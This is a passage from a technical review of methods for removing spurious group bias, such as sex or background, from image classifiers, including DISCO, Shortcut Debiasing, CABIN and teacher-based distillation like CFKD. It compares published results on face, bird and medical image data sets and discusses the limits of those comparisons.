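If a distilled student's fairness comes from group labels, developers could use those labels to train the classifier directly. DISCO does this by penalising predictions that depend on the sensitive attribute. Shortcut Debiasing gives the classifier an artificial substitute for the attribute during training and neutralises the substitute afterwards. CABIN removes the attribute from the image features of an already trained model. All three methods rest on causal arguments, and none uses a teacher to guide the classifier.

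### A penalty derived from a causal diagram

Kavak and colleagues presented DISCO in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In DISCO's causal diagram, the label produces the image, and an attribute B can become linked to the label in three ways. B may cause both the label and the image, as when age affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the look of a brain scan. B may lie on the path from the label to the image, like the background in Waterbirds. The link may also come from how the data were collected, for example from hospital patients only.

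All three cases lead to the same condition:

Ŷ ⊥ B | Y

Among images with the same true label, the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the attribute. When the label is blond hair and the attribute is sex, this is a slightly stricter form of equalized odds, because Ŷ is the classifier's score rather than only its final answer.

The derivation starts from how much more often a classifier predicts "blond" for blond people than for everyone else. For the sex rule on the thousand invented faces, the difference is 96% − 4% = 92 points. Kavak and colleagues split this difference into a stable part, which doesn't depend on B, and parts that run through B. For the sex rule, all 92 points run through sex. They prove that the parts running through B are zero if the condition holds, because the predictions for a given label are then the same for every value of B, and a different mix of women and men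 can't change their average.

A classifier that gives every image the same answer also meets the condition. DISCO therefore adds the condition to the usual classification loss as a penalty:

Total loss = classification loss + λ · dCor²(Ŷ, B | Y)

dCor² = dCov²(Ŷ, B | Y) / √( dVar²(Ŷ | Y) · dVar²(B | Y) )

This is distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike ordinary correlation, is zero only if the two variables are independent. The calculation for blond people starts with two tables, one of the differences in score between every pair of people and one of the differences in sex. Each table is centred by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the table's overall average. The two tables are then multiplied entry by entry, and the average of the products is dCov². The denominator rescales the result.

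If two blond women score 0.9 and two blond men score 0.5, the scores differ exactly where sex differs, so the distance correlation between score and sex is 1. If instead one woman and one man score 0.9 and the other two score 0.5, the distance correlation is 0.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the distance correlation, which avoids one weakness of MFD's penalty. In the earlier example, where every blond woman had a value of 0.01 and every blond man had −0.01, MFD's penalty was almost zero, but the distance correlation is 1.

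The exact calculation used to need too much memory for training because it compares every pair of images at every reference point. One version of the method, DISCOₘ, uses only a random fifth of the reference points. The other, sDISCO, rearranges the algebra so that memory use grows with the square of the batch size instead of the cube.

### What DISCO achieved

FairFace, one of the six data sets, contains images of faces. The target was sex and the sensitive attribute was skin tone. Kavak and colleagues used the data set's "Black" label to mean dark skin, and biased the training data by keeping 90% of the images in which sex and skin tone matched a chosen pattern and 10% of the others. YaleB contains faces lit from different directions, and the task is to recognise the pose. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, on unbiased test images.

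| Balanced accuracy (%) | FairFace, skin tone | Waterbirds, background | YaleB, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, biased data | 74.4 | 73.0 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary training, unbiased data | 90.4 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| DISCOₘ | 86.0 | 86.7 | 80.4 |
| sDISCO | 85.0 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
| Group DRO | 84.0 | 86.5 | – |
| Adversarial training | 84.6 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| c-MMD | 82.4 | 85.3 | – |
| CIRCE | 82.2 | 89.4 | 68.1 |
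| HSCIC | 74.8 | 85.3 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 82.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Fishr | 72.7 | 81.4 | – |

Adversarial training rewards the network for learning features from which a second classifier can't recover the attribute. CIRCE, HSCIC and c-MMD penalise dependence, as DISCO does. IRM and Fishr were designed for training data from several environments. On FairFace, DISCOₘ recovered nearly three quarters of the accuracy lost to biased data. It beat Group DRO by 2.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2.

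The remaining data sets were two of synthetic images with numerical targets and one of sentence pairs. DISCO was best on all three, though only narrowly on two. Kavak and colleagues corrected an error in their sDISCO code before publication, which raised sDISCO's accuracy on YaleB from 69.4% to 77.0% but lowered it on FairFace from 85.4% to 85.0%.

These results measure accuracy, and Kavak and colleagues report no DEO for FairFace, even though the penalty targets equalized odds. They also chose the settings using unbiased validation images, which someone with a biased data set may not have.

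The condition doesn't guarantee that editing a person's sex leaves the prediction unchanged, because a classifier's use of sex can cancel out its use of hair length. The only counterfactual tests used drawings of simple shapes, for which a program can produce exact counterfactuals. In one test, the spurious feature had a similarly small effect on the predictions of sDISCO, CIRCE and HSCIC, but sDISCO predicted the target better, with an R² of 0.72 compared with about 0.60 for the other two (1 is perfect prediction).

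### An artificial substitute for sex

A penalty like DISCO's conflicts with the classification loss, because sex helps to predict hair colour in the training data. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid that conflict in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* by supplying the information about sex in a form that is easy to remove. Zhang and Sang later worked on Rule Eraser.

In the simple version of Shortcut Debiasing, the network's last layer receives 100 numbers along with the image features. During training, these numbers are all 0 for one sex and all 1 for the other. After training, they are all 0.5 for every photograph, so using the network doesn't require knowing the person's sex.

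Suppose the score for "blond" adds 2 for blond hair, and the artificial feature adds 3 for women and subtracts 3 for men. At the midpoint, the artificial feature adds nothing, so only the 2 points for hair remain. CKD achieves the same cancellation using a teacher and editing, neither of which is used here.

This is also a more faithful backdoor adjustment than CID's, because the researchers control the artificial feature, know its value for every training image and average over it in the same proportions for everyone. But they rely on the network to extrapolate, since no training photograph of a man is paired with the women's numbers or with 0.5.

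The adjustment removes only what the network learned from the artificial feature. The simple version cut bias from 40.82 points to 10.09 on blond hair, but only from 26.24 to 24.06 on the "Attractive" label. Switching the artificial feature changed the predicted probability by an average of 26 points for blond hair and 1 point for "Attractive", so the network evidently kept using the faces to predict "Attractive".

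The full version, Active Shortcut Debiasing, makes the 100 numbers trainable. It alternates ordinary training steps with steps that increase the numbers' influence on the score for the correct label. Zhang and colleagues argue that the network then learns the bias from the artificial feature alone. Their derivation shows that this feature can carry the association between sex and the label, but the evidence that the image features stop carrying it comes from experiments.

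The table lists average group accuracy (AGA) first and bias second. Bias is the gap between sensitive groups, averaged over the true labels, as in the Rule Eraser results. The "separate classifiers" method trains one classifier for each sensitive group, without a teacher.

| AGA (%) / bias (points) | CelebA, attractive; sex | CelebA, blond hair; sex | CelebA, big nose; age | UTKFace, gender; ethnicity |
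|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.72 / 26.24 | 78.77 / 40.82 | 75.39 / 17.78 | 88.53 / 15.70 |
| MFD | 77.22 / 20.17 | 79.85 / 38.84 | 75.39 / 16.12 | 87.75 / 13.74 |
| Separate classifiers | 77.53 / 23.01 | 91.44 / 7.76 | 73.98 / 10.63 | 89.81 / 1.62 |
| Active Shortcut Debiasing | 80.54 / 5.18 | 92.02 / 4.97 | 77.80 / 5.38 | 91.10 / 0.96 |

The gains come with almost no loss in overall accuracy. On ordinary CelebA test images, the method averaged 85.86% over four tasks, compared with 86.01% for ordinary training.

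MFD does badly in this direct comparison between a teacherless method and distillation on the same network. But the comparison may be unfair to MFD, which normally trains on batches with equal numbers from every group. Zhang and colleagues state that they sampled the data at random for all the baselines. In MFD's original tests, balanced sampling alone reduced DEO on "Attractive" slightly more than MFD did. If Zhang and colleagues left the balancing out, MFD's poor result here is further evidence that the balancing did more than the teacher.

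### Removing sex from a finished model's features

CLIP can classify a photograph without task-specific training by checking whether the photograph's features are closer to those of the text "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a doctor". But it may also associate nurses with women. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) corrects this association without retraining CLIP.

They first train a small network, the mapper, on 10 million pairs of images and captions to turn CLIP's features for a text into its features for a matching image. The mapper therefore learns from CLIP much as a student does, but it doesn't classify anything. Next, they put "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" through the mapper and take the difference, which gives a direction d for sex. CABIN then removes the part of the photograph's features z that lies along that direction:

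z̃ = z − (z·d / d·d) · d

CABIN's final step is meant to be a backdoor adjustment, which averages the prediction over the attribute's values, weighted by how common each value is in the test data. But in the published formula, the prediction for the cleaned photograph is the same for every value, so averaging changes nothing. If the method follows that formula, all of its effect must come from removing the directions.

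Pang and colleagues measure bias by "skew", the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the data set to its share of the model's confident matches. If women appear in 50% of the photographs but only 40% of the confident matches, their skew is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. A skew of zero is ideal, and MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group.

On FACET, a data set of people labelled by categories such as occupation, CABIN lowered MaxSkew for one version of CLIP from 0.35 to 0.13 for gender, from 0.52 to 0.24 for race and from 0.48 to 0.09 for age. Accuracy fell only from 52.19% to 51.80%. DeAR, an earlier method, lowered them to 0.18, 0.32 and 0.36. DeAR did better than CABIN for gender on FairFace with the same version of CLIP, reaching 0.22 compared with 0.25.

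Skew counts confident matches whether or not they are correct. A model could match women and men to occupations equally often and still make most of its mistakes on women. Pang and colleagues report neither equalized odds nor worst-group accuracy.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports that deleting CLIP's direction for sex, an approach similar to CABIN, did much worse than CFKD on blond hair. But that test retrained the classifying layer and found the direction differently, so it didn't test CABIN itself.

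### What a teacher can supply

Unlike a penalty, which only discourages the classifier from using certain features, a teacher can also guide it toward the features it should use. This matters most when the training data have no counterexamples. If every blond person is a woman and everyone else is a man, sex doesn't vary within either label, and DISCO's formula becomes 0/0. Kavak and colleagues define that as 0, so the penalty disappears and the classifier can learn to predict hair color from sex. They note that debiasing is generally impossible in this situation "without further guidance".

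A teacher can provide that guidance. CFKD and TIPMI both worked in tests where the spurious feature matched the label in every training image. CFKD's teacher judged edited images, and accuracy fell to chance when Bender and colleagues replaced its judgements with random ones. TIPMI's teacher contributed expert measurements that were available only during training.

*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) passes on privileged information through the teacher's explanations, which show how parts of an image affect its answer. The teacher sees each image with the background replaced by random noise, so the method needs an outline of the object. The student sees the original image and learns to match the teacher's explanations. A TIPMI student can sometimes reproduce its teacher's outputs by detecting a shortcut, but it is harder to match explanations that way. The approach suits images with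 misleading backgrounds better than faces, where the same pixels can show both the target and the person's sex.

An accurate model already in use is less certain to help as a teacher. MFD's teacher clearly improved the student on only one of three data sets, and CKD's students were less accurate than their teachers on real faces.

### How much comes from the teacher and how much from the data?

CKD uses both a teacher and additional, edited photographs, so its advantage could come from the photographs. Jung and colleagues gave the same photographs to several other methods, either as extra training data or through pairing. COV is an earlier fairness penalty that uses no teacher.

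| DEO on CelebA, blond hair (points) | Original photographs only | With edited photographs added | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.10 | 44.71 | 51.01 |
| COV | 34.04 | 29.03 | 51.63 |
| Reweighting | 24.21 | 24.63 | 25.56 |
| Repeated reweighting | 22.61 | 36.08 | 22.78 |
| MFD | 19.00 | 14.36 | 23.31 |

Without a teacher, the edited images helped little and sometimes did harm. CKD reached a DEO of 13.23 points with them, so the images alone can't explain its result. Adding a standard teacher to pairing gave a little under half of CKD's improvement over pairing alone, and the rest came with CKD's version of distillation. But repeated reweighting on the original photographs was more accurate than CKD (94.92% versus 93.08%), so the teacher lowered DEO with some loss of accuracy.

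In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, by contrast, adding a teacher usually lowered worst-group accuracy. The distilled networks were also more confident in their predictions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this may explain the networks' mistakes on hard cases.

The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues' teachers were debiased in the same way as the students, so they had little to add except their size, while CKD's averaged target does add information. A teacher seems worth having when it gives the student information that the student's own data and loss do not.

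### What a teacher costs

Using a teacher means training or obtaining a second model and running it on the training images. CKD also needs an edited copy of every training photograph. DISCO needs only one network. In a speed test on FairFace with batches of 1,024 images, sDISCO took 29.1 seconds per pass through the data, about the same as Group DRO. However, unlike CFKD with a human teacher, DISCO needs the sensitive attribute labelled on every training image.

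Human feedback takes time as well. With two kinds of edit, three classifiers and 500 images per kind, a person judging every image would make 3,000 decisions. DiDAE also lets a person label each kind of edit just once, which would reduce that to two decisions because the label carries over to every classifier that uses the same image features. However, this option made the correction less effective on blond hair.

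The student can also inherit the teacher's errors, as CKD's students did from a teacher trained by pairing. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* cites earlier work on imbalanced classes in which students exaggerated their teacher's behaviour. Training with a penalty instead of a teacher avoids this problem, but the penalty can still enforce the wrong condition if the causal diagram is wrong.

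### The comparisons nobody has published

Comparing results across papers can't show whether distillation beats these alternatives. On the blond-hair task in CelebA, MFD more than halved DEO in Jung and colleagues' tests but barely changed the bias in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A method's measured benefit on a given task can evidently vary this much with the training set-up.

DISCO is compared with seven other methods, none of which uses distillation, and CABIN is compared only with unmodified CLIP and two other methods that adjust CLIP's features. Shortcut Debiasing is compared with MFD, but apparently without balanced batches, and it came out before CKD. None of these three papers on teacherless methods measures how often editing the sensitive attribute in images of real faces changes the prediction.

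A fair test would train the same network on the same faces separately with DISCO's penalty, Shortcut Debiasing and CKD, and choose the settings for all of them by the same rule. It would also include CKD with DISCO's penalty added, because a teacher and a penalty can be used together.

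## Do the gains hold when data are scarce and the bias is strong?

Most of the blond-hair results so far come from networks trained on CelebA's full training set, which includes 1,387 blond men. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods, including CFKD, in which the training set had only eight blond men. CFKD ranked first more often than any other method across their data sets, but even its better blond-hair classifier misclassified about a third of blond men.

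### What makes a task harder

A complex target makes a task harder. Blond hair can be recognised by its colour, but telling a primordial follicle from a growing one means counting layers of cells, so a network is more likely to rely on a shortcut in the second task. A network exploits a complex spurious feature less readily than a simple one such as a watermark, but the complex feature is also harder to locate and remove. Sex, for example, shows in a photograph through beards, hairstyles, jaws, eyebrows and make-up, none of which is decisive alone.

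The more strongly the bias correlates with the target, the less a network needs to learn the target itself. In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models to find where fairness methods fail (*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*). None of the methods used a teacher. The images were handwritten digits on a red or blue background, the target was whether the digit was even, and the sensitive attribute was the background colour. The models became more biased when one colour was rare, and more biased still when colour predicted the target. Income data showed the same pattern. The bias grew even though Reddy and colleagues picked each model's best test result on each measure, which makes the models look better.

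Having few counterexamples is a different problem from having a small share of them. Reddy and colleagues separated the two by enlarging the training set up to 1,000 times while keeping blue backgrounds at 0.1% of the images. One of the stronger fairness methods improved as the number of blue images grew, so their scarcity had been limiting its performance. An ordinary network improved little with the extra images, which suggests that its main problem was the imbalance.

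Debiasing is even harder when there are several biases at once. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested seven debiasing methods with the same network and the same procedure for choosing settings. When classifying blond hair in CelebA, three of the five methods that use labels for the bias raised average group accuracy (AGA) from 80.3% to between 87% and 89%, but their accuracy rose only for blond people and fell for everyone else.

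The same five methods were then tested on digits with seven biases, including the colour of the digit, its position and the shapes around it. All five did worse than ordinary training, which reached 42.0%, and Group DRO reached only 27.2%. Giving the methods labels for more of the biases didn't fix this. Seven attributes with ten values each make ten million groups, so nearly all of them are empty. Learning from Failure, which needs no bias labels, did much better at 56.6%, but on CelebA it did worse than ordinary training.

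The remaining difficulty is that the validation images, which people use to choose a method's settings, usually have the same bias as the training images. Shrestha and colleagues studied this with an adjustable measure of accuracy:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α, summed over the groups g

Here p_g is the group's share of the training data. At α = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, at α = 0 it is AGA, and at α = −1 the rare groups count most. The sex rule from the opening example scores 96%, 50% and 4% at these values, while the hair rule scores 90% at all three. When Shrestha and colleagues changed the α used to choose settings for the blond-hair task, accuracy on blond men varied most for Group DRO and the two other label-based methods that had helped.

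### A thousand images, eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender used the five kinds of image from the 2025 CFKD paper. Except for the follicles, which they left as they were, they cut each collection to 1,000 images and built two versions. For blond hair these looked like this:

| | Blond women | Blond men | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Asymmetric | 490 | 10 | 250 | 250 |

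The symmetric version uses the thousand invented faces with half as many counterexamples. In the asymmetric version, only blond men are rare. Training used 800 of the images, including eight blond men, and validation used the other 200, including two. The blond-hair test set had 20,260 photographs.

They trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each data set, then tried to correct that same network with each method. Seven of the nine networks fitted their training images perfectly, including those from rare groups. The network trained on the symmetric blond-hair set correctly classified all eight blond men in its training set, but only 38.2% of those in the test set.

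### Finding a direction for sex

To find the direction for sex in a layer's features, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC take people with the same hair colour and compute

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is the list of features and q is 1 for men and 0 for women. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is just the men's average features minus the women's. Restricting it to one hair colour is meant to keep hair colour out of the direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier for sex can serve instead.

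P-ClArC inserts a step into the network that gives every photograph the same value along v:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ) · a + vvᵀ · z

Here v has length 1, and z is the average for images without the spurious feature, such as those of women. After this step, every face has the same component along the maleness direction as the average woman's face, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell the sexes apart. If the directions for blondness and maleness overlap, the step also removes some of the evidence for blondness. A short round of retraining follows.

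RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and penalises the network for responding to them:

Total loss = cross-entropy + λ · ( ∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v )²

The gradient ∇ₐ measures how fast the class scores f change as the features change, and m selects which classes are included. If a network's score for "blond" falls by 3 for each step towards "male", the squared term is 9, and training shrinks it.

With so few counterexamples, v is unreliable. If six of the eight blond men stand in front of a dark wall, the direction for "male" will include dark walls. In the asymmetric version, the methods can compute v from the people in the training set who aren't blond, 200 of each sex. That may be why both methods helped blond men more in that version.

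### Results for all five methods

In this table, Delzer and Bender gave the true group labels to every method except CFKD, which again relied on an oracle teacher. Each result comes from one starting network, and the study reports no spread across runs. The bottom row is a plain mean of the nine results above it.

| AGA / worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
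|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
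| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
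| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD has the highest AGA in six of the nine rows and the second highest in two more, which makes it the most consistent method overall. But it has the highest worst-group accuracy in only four rows, and its average lead over RR-ClArC shrinks from 5.1 points on AGA to 2.9 on worst-group accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not change AGA and lowered worst-group accuracy. Group DRO and P-ClArC gained less on average but raised AGA in every row.

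DFR's results are uneven. It narrowly has the best AGA on asymmetric Camelyon17 and the second best on the follicles, but it barely helped on the symmetric squares and slightly lowered AGA on asymmetric smiling. One of Delzer and Bender's explanations is that DFR retrains only the last layer, while simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers. But in this study CFKD also retrained only the last layer, and it raised the same squares network from 51.1% to 94.5%, so the necessary information must have been reaching that layer.

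Their other explanation fits better. DFR had 32 images to retrain on, eight from each group, all from the training set. In most cases the network already classified every one of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing left to learn. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before retraining.

DFR normally uses images the network has never seen. Delzer and Bender decided against this because it would have meant giving DFR extra data or taking images away from the starting networks. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since people normally use it to train a network from the beginning, and here it had to repair one that had memorised its training set. The table is a fair guide to repairing an existing classifier from its own small training set, but it probably understates what DFR and Group DRO can do in their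 usual roles.

### What happened to the blond men

For blond hair, where the spurious feature is sex, the worst-group figures all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 165, the size of the smallest test group, so the worst-served group was evidently blond men every time. Knowing that, we can work out how the other three groups did on average:

| Accuracy on blond men / mean of the other three groups (%) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
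|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 38.2 / 84.2 | 35.8 / 85.5 | 39.4 / 84.2 | 38.8 / 86.3 | 55.8 / 80.7 | 52.1 / 88.1 |
| Asymmetric | 40.6 / 88.1 | 41.8 / 88.6 | 43.0 / 88.6 | 55.8 / 84.2 | 66.1 / 82.8 | 67.9 / 93.6 |

The two standard remedies, Group DRO and DFR, barely helped when the training data included only eight blond men, and neither exceeded 43% worst-group accuracy. In the studies of debiased teachers, classifiers debiased with these methods on the full CelebA data reached around 90%. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but it would be unwise to expect the published gains on CelebA to carry over to a small data set.

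RR-ClArC and CFKD do about equally well on blond men. RR-ClArC recognised six more of the 165 men in the symmetric version, and CFKD recognised three more in the asymmetric one. CFKD's advantage is in the other groups, where it gained accuracy and RR-ClArC lost it.

That gain may not come from debiasing. In the asymmetric version, the other three groups were all well represented, yet CFKD also raised their average accuracy from 88.1% to 93.6%. The oracle may simply have made the student a better classifier overall, as it may have in the 2025 test, where there was no correlation to remove.

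CFKD also didn't make the classifier fair. Delzer and Bender don't report equalized-odds disparity (DEO), but their figures put limits on it. In the symmetric version, accuracy on blond women must have been at least 64.3% to be consistent with the averages, so the gap between blond women and blond men was at least 12 points. If blond women did about as well as the other groups, the gap was closer to 36 points. For the asymmetric version, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 13 points, and more likely about 26.

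### Guessing the groups from heat maps

Delzer and Bender ran the four methods that need group labels a second time, with labels inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy starts from a heat map for each image that marks what the network relied on. To make the map, relevance passes backwards through the network, and each neuron j gets a share in proportion to its contribution z:

R_j = ( z_j / Σ z_j′ ) · R

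If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 8, they receive shares of 6 and 2, and so on back to the pixels. SpRAy then uses the same Gaussian kernel as MFD to measure how similar each pair of heat maps is, and groups images with similar maps. Ideally, one cluster contains the images the network judged by the watermark and another contains those it judged by the mouth. A person looks at each cluster and labels all its images together.

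This worked well for the squares, where only three of 1,000 labels were wrong in the symmetric version. In the symmetric version of smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy placed in one rare group belonged there. For blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels in either version, because the images tended to cluster by background colour instead of the person's sex. Background colour was probably correlated with hair colour in those 1,000 photographs, a bias that had not been introduced deliberately.

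Even the successes needed expert help, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. The researchers drew most of the clusters by hand, and they knew which feature they were looking for. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* cites user studies in which heat maps were no better than similar training examples at helping people judge a model's decisions.

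| AGA (%), true labels → inferred labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
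| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Inferred labels usually made results worse, as expected. On the squares, however, RR-ClArC improved by 7.2 points on the symmetric version when three labels changed, and P-ClArC lost 9 points on the asymmetric version when about seven did. So few labels are unlikely to explain such large changes, which are probably mostly due to chance. The study had no repeated runs, so these two changes are the best available hint of how noisy the results are. CFKD's lead of 4.6 points on symmetric blond hair is smaller than either change.

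### Choosing a model with two photographs

Much of that noise comes from the validation set. It contains only two blond men, so accuracy on blond men can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one photograph changes AGA by 12.5 points. A classifier that recognises half of all blond men has a 25% chance of getting both right, while one that recognises 80% has a 36% chance of missing at least one, so the weaker classifier may score higher.

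Trying more settings makes this worse, because more classifiers can score well on validation by luck. P-ClArC can be applied at 13 places in the network. RR-ClArC has the same choice, plus a penalty weight that Delzer and Bender varied between 0.1 and 10 million. On asymmetric blond hair, P-ClArC had its best validation score at layer 1 but its best test score at layer 6, so they chose the wrong layer. On the follicles, computing v differently would have given 81.1% instead of 76.6%, but the worse version scored higher on validation.

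Wrong group labels also hurt performance here. With inferred labels on symmetric smiling, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score reached only 57.0% on the test set, while the model ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one trained with true labels. The inferred labels were therefore accurate enough for correcting the network but not for selecting the best corrected model.

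DFR and Group DRO have few settings to choose, which limits the harm. CFKD avoids the problem by stopping when feedback accuracy is highest. It also adds edited images to the validation set, so the rare groups are no longer represented by only two images. Both the stopping rule and the added images depend on the oracle's judgement, and the other methods had no comparable source of feedback. Delzer and Bender otherwise used CFKD's default settings because a large search would have taken too long. Those defaults came from earlier work by the same group, partly on the same kinds of image, so they may already have suited these images.

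### Has anyone else tested CFKD?

The study is presented as a reproducibility study, but it isn't independent, since Bender co-created CFKD and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper. CFKD's AGA scores on the four symmetric data sets and the follicles match those in the 2025 paper to the decimal, so they appear to be the same results republished. Only the four asymmetric results are new for CFKD. It came first in two, came second in one, and failed in the other.

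DFR's scores did change between the two papers. On the follicles, its score rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. On symmetric blond hair, it fell from 77.5% to 73.1%. A competing method's score can evidently change by more than the gap between methods, even when the same researchers run the test.

No outside group appears to have published a re-test. The newest CFKD results, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, come from the same Berlin laboratory. In independent benchmarks, ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten other debiasing methods, but according to Delzer and Bender, none of those benchmarks includes CFKD or RR-ClArC.

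The best evidence that CFKD works with scarce data and strong bias therefore still comes from its creators. Bender and colleagues varied the number of images and the strength of the correlation for squares and smiling faces. As the correlation grew, DFR and RR-ClArC got sharply worse, while CFKD held steady on the squares and fairly steady on the faces. With more images, the other methods improved faster than CFKD but still performed worse. There is no such experiment with sex as the spurious feature.

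### Since 2021

Researchers have made progress on two of the problems that the 2021 studies raised. CFKD can create counterexamples when the data contain few or none, which no method in Shrestha and colleagues' comparison could do. Delzer and Bender kept the bias in their validation images, whereas many methods were originally tuned on validation sets with plenty of rare cases.

Debiasing with several biases present at once remains largely untested. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD can handle them, because different edits of the same photograph can expose different features. But their main experiments and the 2026 study each measure one bias per data set, and the background colours found by chance using SpRAy suggest that real photographs rarely have just one. This matters for faces because Jung and colleagues found signs that a network trained to ignore sex relied more on hair length.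 None of these studies trained a classifier on a small set of faces in which sex, age and skin colour were all correlated with the target.

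## Do the gains hold on medical images?

It is easy to see whether a person in a photograph is blond, and once the hair is visible, the person's sex adds no information about its color. Diagnosing disease from a scan is harder because the signs can be faint and because the patient's age may be real evidence about whether the disease is present.

Networks are more likely to rely on shortcuts when the signs of disease are faint. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many X-rays in public collections show patients who already have a chest drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet. Scanners also leave traces in images, so if a hospital with an older scanner treats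 mostly older patients, image noise becomes a clue to age.

### When age is part of the diagnosis

HAM10000 is a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. In the version used in most fairness studies, 26.9% of the lesions from patients over 60 are malignant, compared with 9.6% of those from younger patients. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain what happens if a network's features contain no information about age at all. The classifier must then call equal shares of both age groups malignant, and its error rates e in the two groups can't both be low:

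e₀ + e₁ ≥ | π₀ − π₁ |

Here π is the share of each group that has the disease. For HAM10000, the two error rates must add up to at least 17.3 points, however good the network is.

MFD and DISCO use a milder requirement, matching the groups only within each diagnosis, so different shares of each group can test positive. But if older patients' tumours are more advanced on average, matching the groups means giving tumours at different stages the same features. A predicted risk of 30% may also correspond to different real risks in the two groups.

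Parikh and colleagues tested both requirements on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They removed half of the women with the disease from the data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. For fluid in the lungs, ordinary training gave an AUC of 84% and a gap in equalized odds of 10 points. Matching the sexes within each diagnosis cut the gap to 2 points, and matching them regardless of diagnosis cut it to 5. Each method lowered AUC by only one point.

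The second result looks better than the theory predicts, probably because the method removed only some of the information about sex. A separate classifier could still recover sex from the features with an AUC of 62%, down from 98%. On one table of personal records, where the removal was almost complete, AUC fell from 90% to 71% and the gap grew from 5 points to 31. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) also reports that erasing only the age information a linear model could extract from chest X-ray features reduced the disparity between age groups. Weakening the link to a sensitive attribute can therefore help even where removing it completely would do harm.

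### A separate teacher for each group

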